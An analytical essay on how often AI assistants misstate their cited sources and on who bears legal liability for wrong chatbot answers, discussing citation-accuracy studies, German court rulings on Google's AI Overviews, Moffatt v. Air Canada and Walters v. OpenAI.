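- SourceCheckup, an automated test by Wu and colleagues in *Nature Communications*, looked at medical answers and does measure support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises its main results: the sources didn't fully support 50–90% of answers from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, they failed to support about 30% of individual statements.

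The often-quoted 90% from SourceCheckup is the share of answers with at least one unsupported statement, so it includes long answers that are otherwise well sourced.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Checking 761,495 citations by hand would take far too long, so these researchers used AI systems for most of the grading and had people check a small sample. Agreement between the AI and human grades was often good. In CITETRACE, the AI judge's fidelity grade matched the majority grade of three human annotators in 90.5% of 200 cases. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI judge's grade matched the human grade in 98 of 100 cases.

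Those samples test the errors a judge reports better than the ones it misses. Xu and colleagues checked 20 claims from each of five grades, and every "unsupported" or "contradicted" verdict held up. The two mistakes were among the 40 claims the judge had passed, where its grade was too generous. The judge passed 87,204 claims in all and found only 10,816 mismatches, so even a low error rate among passed claims could add substantially to the total. If both mistakes hid a real mismatch, the same 5% rate would mean about 4,400 more that the judge missed.

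Agnoli and colleagues' judge, a program called HallOumi, erred in the other direction. On 100 statements that people also graded, it passed 51 of the 67 that people considered supported (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 that they didn't (9.1%). These rates make it possible to correct the headline figure. Let *p* be the true share of supported statements. HallOumi should then pass 76.1% of that share and 9.1% of the rest:

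$$0.761p + 0.091(1 - p) = 0.471$$

Solving this gives *p* = 0.567, the 56.7% that the paper reports. The correction is based on only 100 statements, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

Changing the judge can change the result just as much. *OpenBioRQ* had two models grade the same 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers. A GLM model judged that 15.9% of the papers didn't support the claim, compared with 10.6% for Claude Opus. The GLM judge was stricter than Opus on citations by Qwen and DeepSeek models but more lenient on those by GLM-5.1 (56.7% against 64.9%). This could be bias towards its own model family, but GLM-5.1 supplied only 97 citations.

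Quality scores are even less reliable. Amani and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and relevance, and their AI judge's scores were within one point of the human graders' scores only 67–77% of the time.

A figure such as 30.6% is best read as roughly a quarter to two-fifths under the study's definition. Comparisons between models within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, provided the researchers extracted every model's claims in the same way.

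### Newer models

Most of these tests used models from early 2026 or before. Developers have since released stronger models, but these may not make fewer citation errors. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, newer versions were not consistently better. Support rose from 51.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% for Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% for Opus 4.6, and from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 to 47.7% for GPT-5.4. In CITETRACE, larger models were barely more faithful than smaller ones from the same company, and sometimes less faithful.

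*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) is the closest thing to a test of the latest models. It examines how AI systems answer when asked whether anyone has already studied a given research question. When a paper was related to the question but not very close to it, three of the systems, Astra, Luna and Sonnet, described it as a near match 18–24% of the time. In most of these cases the system also acknowledged that the question was still open, so its conclusion could be right even though it misdescribed the cited paper.

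In a separate comparison, the researchers supplied the papers directly, which removed search as a cause of error. Independent checks still rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match. The systems did better when they checked their own claims, catching 21 of the 26 wrong ones but also rejecting 3 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small and the task is narrow, but the results suggest that newer models can often recognise a misstatement they have just made.

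### A deployer's own assistant

Like the studies of causes, these measurements don't cover assistants that answer from a shop's or public body's own policies. Onweller and colleagues exclude company assistants that cite internal documents, and name them as a subject for future work.

Such an assistant may have a lower error rate. A question about returns needs only one or two documents, so it is closer to the two-search condition, where about 80% of claims had support, than to a 150-search report. The answer is also shorter, which leaves less room for unsourced background. But an error may do more harm, because a returns answer is often a single number that the customer will act on, while many unsupported statements in a research report are harmless.

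A shop can measure its assistant's error rate more easily than researchers can measure Google's, because it knows the correct answers. It could write several hundred realistic questions, including some about exceptions, and have an employee check each reply against the policy. If the assistant answered 300 randomly chosen questions without an error, the shop could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, since an assistant with a 1% error rate would do that only about 5% of the time. At a 1% error rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 returns questions a month would still give about 100 customers a wrong answer.

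## Who answers for the assistant's words

Suppose the shop's assistant gives 100 customers a month the wrong returns deadline. Some of them will send coats back too late, and somebody has to bear the loss. The assistant can't, because it owns nothing and can't be sued. A court has to attribute its words to someone, usually the deployer, and can do so on more than one legal basis. The basis affects which defences the deployer can raise and whether it can pass the loss on to someone else.

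### The answer as the deployer's own statement

Courts can treat the assistant's answer like any other text a business shows its customers. If a shop's poster misprints the returns period as "60 days", the shop is responsible for the poster, regardless of whether the printer had authority to change the returns policy.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reasoned this way on 12 May 2026 in a case about a cosmetic clinic. The clinic's directors, known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", work there as doctors. A consumer association sued after the clinic's chatbot, asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, said yes and offered an appointment. Neither man has that qualification, and the clinic's website had never claimed otherwise.

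The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that another company had built it and given it only the clinic's own web texts, which were correct. The court held the clinic responsible anyway, because the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and could control how it dealt with customers. After the complaint, the clinic had an instruction added for questions about specialists and a filter added to block the word, which the court took as proof of that control. The court therefore treated the chatbot as a technical means of communication and not a third party, even though no human had decided on any single answer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the result is consistent with the 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot.

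This is the closest German case to the coat example, since the deployer's own page was right and its assistant was wrong. But the court did not have to decide what a misled patient could recover, because the association wanted the false statements stopped. The court ordered that, plus €260 for the association's warning letter. The ruling is not final, since the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, according to a case note by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

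In the UK, the CMA guidance of 9 March 2026 leads to much the same place by treating a business's AI agent like an employee, whoever supplied it. The CMA also describes what it expects a deployer to do:

- test the agent before customers use it
- have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly
- change its instructions quickly if, for example, it keeps misinforming people about their cancellation rights

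A business that buys an agent and never checks whether the supplier trained it properly may itself break the law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. However, the guidance is only the regulator's reading of the law, and a fine would not refund the coat buyer's £240.

### Agency and apparent authority

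Software companies call many assistants "agents", but in law an agent is a person with the power to change someone else's legal position, as a shop worker does when selling the shop's goods.

Suppose the shop puts a uniformed worker at its returns desk and privately tells her never to accept returns after 30 days. She tells a customer that he has 60. She had no actual authority to do so, but she may have had apparent authority, which depends on what the shop led customers to believe. The leading English case is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), and US and Canadian law are similar. The shop must have presented her, by words or conduct, as someone who could decide such things, and the customer must have relied on that without knowing of the limit. Her own claim to have the authority isn't enough, but the shop probably presented her that way by putting her at the desk in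 uniform.

An AI assistant can't be an agent in the strict legal sense. Agents consent to act for someone, owe that person loyalty, and may have to compensate a customer if they claim an authority they lack. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Treating the assistant as a tool mostly takes a defence away from the shop. Unlike a worker, a tool has no authority to exceed, so the shop can't disown the 60 days by saying it never authorised the assistant to offer them. Courts can still borrow the useful part of the doctrine and look at what the shop led people to believe. A customer couldn't reasonably take an offer to pay off her mortgage as the shop's, but she can reasonably take an answer about returns that way if the shop put the assistant on its site to deal with returns.

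### Electronic-transactions statutes

Around 1999, North American legislatures dealt with part of this problem for programs that took orders and sent fixed replies. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A federal statute, E-SIGN, has a similar rule that applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Most Canadian provinces have comparable statutes. A bill introduced in New York would make businesses liable for misleading information from their chatbots.

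So a US or Canadian shop can't escape a contract just because no employee saw the conversation. These statutes don't settle whether "you have 60 days" was a promise. They also treat the two sides' mistakes differently. Under the US uniform act, a customer who makes an error when dealing with the shop's program can sometimes undo the transaction, for instance if the program gave her no chance to correct it. The shop has no matching right when its program makes an error and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

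German courts have reached a similar position. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a customer booking flights online had entered the second passenger's name as "not yet known", and the airline's system had processed the booking. The court held that such automated declarations come from the company that uses the computer, not from the computer, and that their meaning depends on how a human reader would understand them.

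### The Munich judgment

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I rejected the argument that a search engine only passes on what other people have published (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). A shop has a weaker argument, because it can hardly deny that its returns assistant speaks about the shop's own returns.

The plaintiffs were a publishing house and its subsidiary. When users typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026 that search produced an AI Overview that opened with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, frequent name changes and ignored complaints, and connected the publisher with companies it had nothing to do with. Six days later, a second overview added surprise invoices for "Premium Gold" packages to the list. The first source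 listed was a law firm's warning about a different business. It did not mention the plaintiffs, and none of the links connected them with that business.

German law lets a court order someone to stop interfering with another person's rights even without proof of fault. It distinguishes direct interferers, who cause the harm themselves, from indirect ones, who contribute to it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as indirect interferers for ordinary search results. A search engine has to act only after someone gives it specific notice of an obvious violation, unless a reasonable average user would think it had adopted the content as its own. The court also told lower courts to be cautious about finding that a search engine had done so. Google wanted the same rule applied to its AI overviews.

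The Munich court called the overview Google's own statement (paragraphs 30–36), partly because of its form. The overview answered the query with "yes", sorted the material under headings that no linked page used, and finished with advice. The court gave more weight to its content, which included claims found in none of the search results. A further reason was that Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone had influence over its algorithms.

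Google replied that the links show users whose information they are reading, and that everyone knows AI text needs checking. The court answered in paragraph 43 that people normally remain liable for a false statement even if further research would have disproved it. It compared the overview with a newspaper's front page. German courts protect people against a false headline that makes complete sense by itself, even if the article inside gets the facts right, because some people read only the front page. The overview also made complete sense by itself, and it carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link behind it.

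That reasoning is strong for the publisher but much weaker for the coat buyer. The publisher is harmed when other people believe the overview, and it can't make them check the links. The coat buyer read the answer herself and could have found the correct period by clicking one link.

The court also found it fair to expect Google to check its overviews. A search engine can't easily find out whether other people's pages are true, because it has no contact with their authors. But it can compare its own overview with the pages underneath without contacting anyone (paragraphs 39 and 45). The court left open whether the duty starts only after a complaint, since the plaintiffs had complained on 2 February. Google first replied that it couldn't handle the matter through the email address they had used. They tried again through its online form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.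 The court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because the plaintiffs might then have had nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

The court seems right that checking is possible, since AI models used as graders already compare answers with their sources in bulk, though imperfectly. But the check has to use the full page, not only the passage the model received.

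### Google's side of the case

Some of the accusations had a basis online. Reviewers had complained about subscriptions they paid for and never received, unjustified payment reminders, and changes of name. The court held that anonymous reviews don't establish facts, and that Google had the burden of proving such damaging claims true. It also held that Google had adopted the reviewers' claims by asserting them itself.

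This goes further than the point about missing sources. It suggests that an assistant can make its deployer liable even when a page supports the claim, if the assistant restates "several reviewers complain that" as fact. I think this is better read as a reason for the assistant to keep the attribution, though a deployer might well object that it makes summarising criticism risky.

Google also pointed out that the text had already changed. By the time of the judgment, the overview warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. The court replied that Google had given no binding undertaking and that the old claims might reappear. Google's broadest argument, that liability would make AI in search impossible, failed because Google offered no evidence for it. A duty to check after complaints seems manageable. Liability for every overview from the moment it appears would be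 a much heavier burden at Google's scale. Xu and colleagues found about one contradicted fact for every three overviews, though most of those contradictions would defame nobody.

The plaintiffs lost on two points. They wanted to ban the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, but the court did not find it damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the plaintiffs' sworn statement didn't mention it. They also wanted to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. Neither overview contained that sentence. It was at most a conclusion that readers might draw, which the court would not forbid. Google had to pay 80% of the court fees and the plaintiffs 10% each.

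The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so the plaintiffs had to make their case credible, partly with a sworn statement, but did not need the full proof that a trial requires. They won an order backed by fines of up to €250,000 per breach, but no damages. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026; Nieuws.nl, *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid*, 2026). Appeals in German injunction proceedings stop at the regional level, so the Federal Court of Justice is more likely to consider the issue through the Hamm case, which was a full lawsuit.

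### Disagreement among German courts

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on Munich's position and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm in support. A later decision on AI Mode, Google's conversational search, fits that view. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a hospital doctor. Google refused to act on two complaints. On 24 September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court followed Munich and banned the statements. The court remarked that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI and learned that he was right. That seems optimistic, since a chatbot may also give in to a wrong objection.

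LG Berlin II (2026) doesn't fit with the Munich decision, which came four days earlier. A perfume company complained that Google's AI answers named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. The court dismissed the application, holding that a reasonably attentive user recognises the AI text as a new format for search results, with links throughout, and doesn't take it for Google's own content. The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It points out that search engines have always sorted and presented other people's information automatically, and doubts that putting the result into sentences should change who is responsible.

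The two courts plainly disagree about how users see an AI Overview, but their results conflict less. The Berlin court was applying EU trade mark law, under which Google would be liable only if it had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The perfume company objected to the names regardless of their source, and the case did not depend on whether the answers misreported the linked pages. Treating Google as a messenger makes sense when its answer matches the sources, but little sense when the answer makes a claim that no source made.

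The Frankfurt Regional Court had considered false overviews earlier, on 10 September 2025, under competition law. A group of doctors objected to an overview about penis enlargement surgery. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes their theory that users who get their answer from an overview stop visiting the websites, so a false overview from a dominant search engine could unfairly obstruct the businesses behind those sites. The court accepted that this was possible in principle but refused the injunction. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the court found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole.

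This is consistent with the Munich court's point about front pages. The Frankfurt court expected users to read the whole overview, and the Munich court did not expect them to read the pages it links to. So a correct qualification may protect the deployer from liability if it is in the answer's next sentence, but may not if it is only on the linked page.

### Passing the loss to the developer

Once the shop has paid the coat buyer, whether it can recover the money from the developer depends mainly on their contract. Developers' standard terms commonly supply the service "as is", make the business customer responsible for checking the output, and cap liability at about a year's fees. If the shop pays £50 a month, the cap is £600. If ten of the 100 misinformed customers each lose £240, one month of wrong answers costs the shop £2,400, which is £1,800 more than the cap.

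Some developers also give indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from certain claims. The well-known ones mostly concern copyright and would not cover a wrong returns period. A large retailer can negotiate for more, but a small shop usually has to accept the terms on the developer's website. English courts can strike out an unreasonable cap on liability in standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, but the Act usually does not apply to a contract governed by Californian law. German courts control standard terms between businesses more strictly.

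Without a useful contract term, the shop has few other options. England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets someone who has compensated a victim recover a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. But the developer probably isn't liable to the coat buyer, because it has no contract with her and English law rarely makes a company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss.

Insurance is becoming less certain. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for management and professional liability. These exclusions matter most for cases like the one in Munich, because US general liability policies often cover defamation. They change little in the coat example, since such policies don't normally pay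 for refunds owed to customers. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, sell cover for AI systems that perform worse than expected.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive mostly doesn't help here. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so an injured person can claim from a developer without proving fault. But only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. Neither the shop nor a customer who lost £240 on a late return could therefore claim under it.

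Even a user who is physically injured after following an assistant's wrong answer may have difficulty getting compensation. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was hurt after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that wrong advice in a newspaper doesn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information from its definition of a product. A developer would argue that its assistant's answer is information, while the injured user would argue that defective software produced it. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new rules. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims for harm caused by AI.

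### Should the party best able to prevent the error pay?

Legal economists, following Guido Calabresi, often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to fix the problem. When an assistant gives the wrong returns period, which party that is depends on what caused the error.

| Cause of "60 days" | Cheap precaution | Who can usually take it |
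|---|---|---|
| Old copy of the page | Update the stored copy whenever the policy changes | The shop, if it controls updates; otherwise the developer |
| Coat exception cut off | Give the model the whole page | The developer |
| Answer from memory | Tell the model to use only the page | Whoever writes the instructions |
| Two pages merged | Check each answer against both pages | The developer |
| Unclear policy | Rewrite it | The shop |

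The developer should often pay for losses caused by the assistant's errors. Suppose 5,000 shops use an assistant that cuts pages in the wrong places, and each loses £200 a year as a result. The developer could fix the software for £50,000, while each shop would have to spend £300 a year on testing to catch the errors itself. If every shop bears its own loss, none will spend £300 to save £200, and together they will lose £1 million a year. Competition might push the developer to fix the fault anyway, but shops can rarely compare error rates before they buy.

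The shop should pay the coat buyer, rather than send her to the developer, and then recover from the developer whatever part of the loss came from faults under the developer's control. She probably doesn't know which company built the assistant, and she can't tell whether the error came from a badly cut passage or an old copy of the source. The shop chose the supplier, earns money from the sale, and can switch the assistant off, which no customer can do.

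For that recovery, small shops would need either better contracts than most can get or a law that limits the caps. They would also need evidence of which passage the model received, to show whose fault the answer was. So the supply contract should require the developer to keep the retrieved passages and the version of the instructions in use. An English customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, though data protection law may make it hard to justify keeping her whole conversation for that long.

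## Whether the user should have opened the link

If the shop has to answer for its assistant's words, its best remaining argument is that the coat buyer could have checked them by opening the link to the returns page that the assistant gave her. Negligent misrepresentation is the civil wrong of carelessly making a false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The shop's argument matters most in a claim of this kind, because a customer who should have opened the link did not rely reasonably on the assistant's answer.

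### The five elements

Canadian courts take their list of elements from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993). In that case an employer had described a job on a major project to an accountant without telling him that the project's funding was not secure. For the coat, the customer would have to prove that:

1. the shop owed her a duty of care, which is easy to show when a seller advises its own customer
2. the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
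3. the shop made it carelessly
4. she reasonably relied on it
5. her reliance caused her a loss

Carelessness can be hard to prove, since she knows nothing about how the shop tested its assistant. English law helps some claimants here. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business whose false statement led someone into a contract with it must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. (For consumers, a separate set of statutory rights sometimes replaces this claim.)

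US law is narrower. Tennessee courts, like those of many other states, follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers false information that a business carelessly supplies to guide others "in their business transactions". The word "business" can exclude some claims. In *Allen v. Steele* (2011), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no claim over what a lawyer told them at a first meeting about a possible lawsuit, because that was not guidance for a business transaction. A US shop could similarly argue that buying a coat, though a transaction, isn't business for the buyer.

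American courts also worry about liability to an unlimited number of people. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) discusses people who relied on news that Google's search engine had misdated, without checking it. Nobody was liable for their losses. Almost every state bars ordinary negligence claims for purely financial loss, and another rule protects suppliers of information from misrepresentation claims with no predictable limit. A company whose general-purpose assistant has millions of users could raise the same concern. A shop couldn't do so as easily, because its assistant is telling one customer about one purchase, and her loss is unlikely to be much more than the price of the coat.

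### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot that contradicted the page it linked to is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares (reduced prices after a death in the family). According to the reply, a passenger who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel". Under the policy on that page, passengers could not ask for the reduced rate after completing their travel.

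Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed claiming it retroactively. Moffatt flew out on 12 November, applied for the refund on the 17th, and flew home on the 18th. Because the application came before the return flight, Moffatt could perhaps have argued that the travel wasn't complete even by the page's rule, but the decision doesn't address this.

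Months of emails followed. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the right page.

Moffatt argued the case without a lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers supplied it, and dealt with liability in a few short paragraphs:

- The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" (paragraph 27). News reports often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it is his description of the airline's position. He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website.
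- The airline had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. It had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another (paragraph 28).
- Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because nothing told a customer which part of the site was accurate (paragraph 29).
- Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare (paragraph 30).
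- The airline also relied on its tariff, the set of terms that governs its tickets and can sometimes override a misquoted rule, but never produced the relevant part. Rivers held that it had not proved any defence based on its contract (paragraph 31).

Paragraph 28 helps the coat buyer, but its criticism is that Air Canada failed to give an explanation, and another business might give one. A shop could explain that its staff write the returns page to set its terms, while the assistant only paraphrases it. That is a fair distinction, but few customers would know it, and a customer who sees the page cited beside the answer will probably assume that the assistant has read it for her. The explanation is much better when a general-purpose assistant cites a shop's page, because the page belongs to the business that sets the policy and the assistant does not.

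The decision gives little reasoning for its finding of carelessness. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets this on his blog and suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the chatbot. The airline might still have lost, but a deployer with good testing records could make a much better case that it was not careless.

*Moffatt* is also not clearly a case about generative AI. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the decision describes it only as an automated system. An update on Barry Sookman's blog, citing the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, reports that the airline had not built it with AI. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If someone at the airline typed the 90-day rule into a script, the error was an ordinary drafting mistake, and a tribunal could more easily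 find carelessness in that than in a model's one-off misreading of a page.

### What Moffatt recovered

The airline had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages contain two slips of $10 each:

| | Tribunal's total | Total of its own line items |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the two flights | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Due at the bereavement fare | $979.48 | $969.48 |
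| Difference | $650.88 | $670.88 |

The basis for the award is more puzzling than the arithmetic. Rivers set out to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, but he had also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare without it. On that finding, Moffatt would have kept the $1,640.36 and missed the trip, so the loss was the price of the tickets minus the value of the flights. Rivers instead awarded Moffatt the difference between the fare paid and the fare the chatbot had led them to expect, as if the airline had broken a promise.

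The same sum could be correct for another reason. If the chatbot had told Moffatt to apply before flying, Moffatt might have done so and paid the lower fare. The tribunal made no finding about that.

This matters for the customer who was abroad until day 44 and would have bought the coat anyway. She should get no damages for a careless misstatement, but a court that copied the calculation in *Moffatt* would give her £240. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia, so a court should follow *Moffatt* only if it finds the reasons persuasive.

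### How much checking the law expects

Courts were once much harder on people who didn't check what they were told. *Letellier v. Small*, a Maine decision, traces the state's rule to an 1851 case in which the court refused to help a plaintiff who "might easily" have found out the truth. In 1884 a buyer lost because public records would have shown that the seller had misstated the land's value.

The Florida Supreme Court's *Besett v. Basnett* (1980) shows how far the law has moved. A Connecticut couple bought a fishing lodge whose sellers had allegedly described 1.44 acres as about 5.5, overstated its income, and called a leaking roof brand new. The trial court dismissed their claim because they didn't allege that they had investigated. An appeal court reversed, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the reversal, adopting sections 540 and 541 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under those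 sections, the victim of a fraudulent statement may rely on it even if she could have discovered the truth without much trouble or expense, unless she knows it is false or its falsity is obvious.

But those sections are about fraud, and nobody supposes that the shop lied about its returns. For careless statements, section 552A of the Restatement bars a claimant from recovering if she was negligent in relying on them. Many states reduce her damages instead, as the Florida court did in 1997 in *Gilchrist Timber v. ITT Rayonier*. So a US court could hold the coat buyer 25% responsible for not opening the link and award her £180 of a £240 loss.

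English courts have been more willing to excuse people who trusted the answer they were given. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor bought a house together with a share in a legal practice after the seller overstated the practice's income. The buyer hadn't studied papers the seller offered him, which would have revealed the truth, but the Court of Appeal still let him out of the contract. *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992) is closer to the coat example because it involved carelessness and damages. A tenant's solicitors accepted a wrong answer about the landlord's own lease without asking to read it. The judge accepted that the tenant's carelessness could in principle reduce the damages, but refused to reduce them because the landlord had intended the tenant to rely on the answer. A shop that provides an assistant for returns questions presumably intends customers to rely on its answers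 too.

### When reliance fails

In the Restatement's example of an obvious falsehood, a seller describes a horse as sound when the buyer can see that it has only one eye. The buyer can't recover, because the slightest inspection would have revealed the defect. The same would apply if a shop's AI assistant offered 60 years for returns. An offer of 60 days isn't obviously false, since some shops do allow that long.

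The shop might argue that clicking a link takes no more effort than looking at a horse. The Restatement partly supports this, since it treats a falsehood as obvious if "a mere cursory glance" would expose it. A link to a one-line notice that coats have a 30-day limit comes close to meeting that test. But many returns pages take more than a glance. If the page opens with a general 60-day rule and reaches coats two sentences later, a customer who clicked and read only the first line would be more convinced of the wrong answer.

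Knowing about the conflict would be a bigger problem for her. If she had read the page the previous evening and remembered 30 days, she couldn't simply pick the figure she preferred. But her position would improve if she asked the assistant which was right and it repeated 60, because she would have checked with the shop by the means the shop provided.

Some interfaces show the source without a click, for example by printing the cited passage beside the claim. English law is strict about documents that a claimant had in front of them. In *Peekay v ANZ* (2006), a bank employee described an investment inaccurately, and the investor later signed papers containing the true terms without reading them. The Court of Appeal held that the earlier description hadn't induced him to invest, because he had relied on his own assumption that the papers matched it. A shop could make a similar argument if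 its checkout page showed "Coats: returns within 30 days" just above the payment button, but the argument would be weaker because a shopper buying a coat doesn't sign and initial documents as an investor does.

The user's expertise also matters. According to the Restatement, a defect that any experienced horseman would notice may not be obvious to a beginner. New York courts are stricter with commercial parties. The Commercial Division Blog reports a decision dismissing an investor's fraud claims under the rule that a sophisticated party can't claim justified reliance if it ignored available ways of checking. Unlike the woman buying one coat, a retailer ordering 500 for resale would have a hard time explaining why nobody on its staff read the supplier's returns terms.

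### Walters v. OpenAI

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia trial court on 19 May 2025, a user's expertise and the warnings he received helped defeat another person's defamation claim. The question was how a reader would understand the words, which overlaps with whether it would be reasonable to rely on them.

Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the same document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. He kept trying, and it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money, though the real complaint didn't mention Walters.

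Riehl had the complaint and a press release about it. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, he was also on the foundation's board. Within about 90 minutes he knew ChatGPT's summary was false, and he never published it.

The court gave three separate reasons for ruling against Walters. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". There was no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone at fault under the higher standard for public figures. And Walters admitted he had suffered no damage.

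OpenAI's warnings helped show that Riehl wouldn't have believed the text. The court also treated these "robust and recurrent warnings", quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, as part of the company's reasonable care. Walters had argued that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who begins by admitting that the story may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). He also argued that people expect facts from a product offered as a research tool.

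The facts make this case a poor guide to the coat example. ChatGPT had told Riehl in the same conversation that it couldn't open the document it then summarised. That warning was far more informative than a standing notice that AI makes mistakes, because it identified the particular answer to distrust. The coat buyer's assistant, by contrast, cited the page, implying that it had read it. Riehl also didn't act on the text, so he would have had no misrepresentation claim even if the output had been entirely believable.

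A pending case, *LTL LED v. Google*, has facts closer to hers. A Minnesota solar company alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, beside sources that didn't support the claim. The company says this led customers to cancel contracts. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* contrasts those readers with Riehl because they had no inside knowledge and the citations made the claim look reliable. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026.

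### What users do with links

People rarely open the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

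At that rate, one of the shop's 100 misinformed customers would open the returns page. The real number could well be higher. Pew's figure covers every kind of search, including many where a wrong answer wouldn't have mattered, and someone about to spend £240 has more reason to check. Pew also recorded at most three links per summary and collected the summaries in April, so it may have missed some clicks.

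A link may influence users who don't open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. For part of the group, the software replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

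Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations earned no more trust than one. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. The exception was answers whose random citations the participant had checked, which averaged 7.55 for trust, against 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

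People checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, about 10%, although 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. Checking here meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. That exposes a link to an unrelated site, but it would not have helped the coat buyer, because the address was the shop's returns page.

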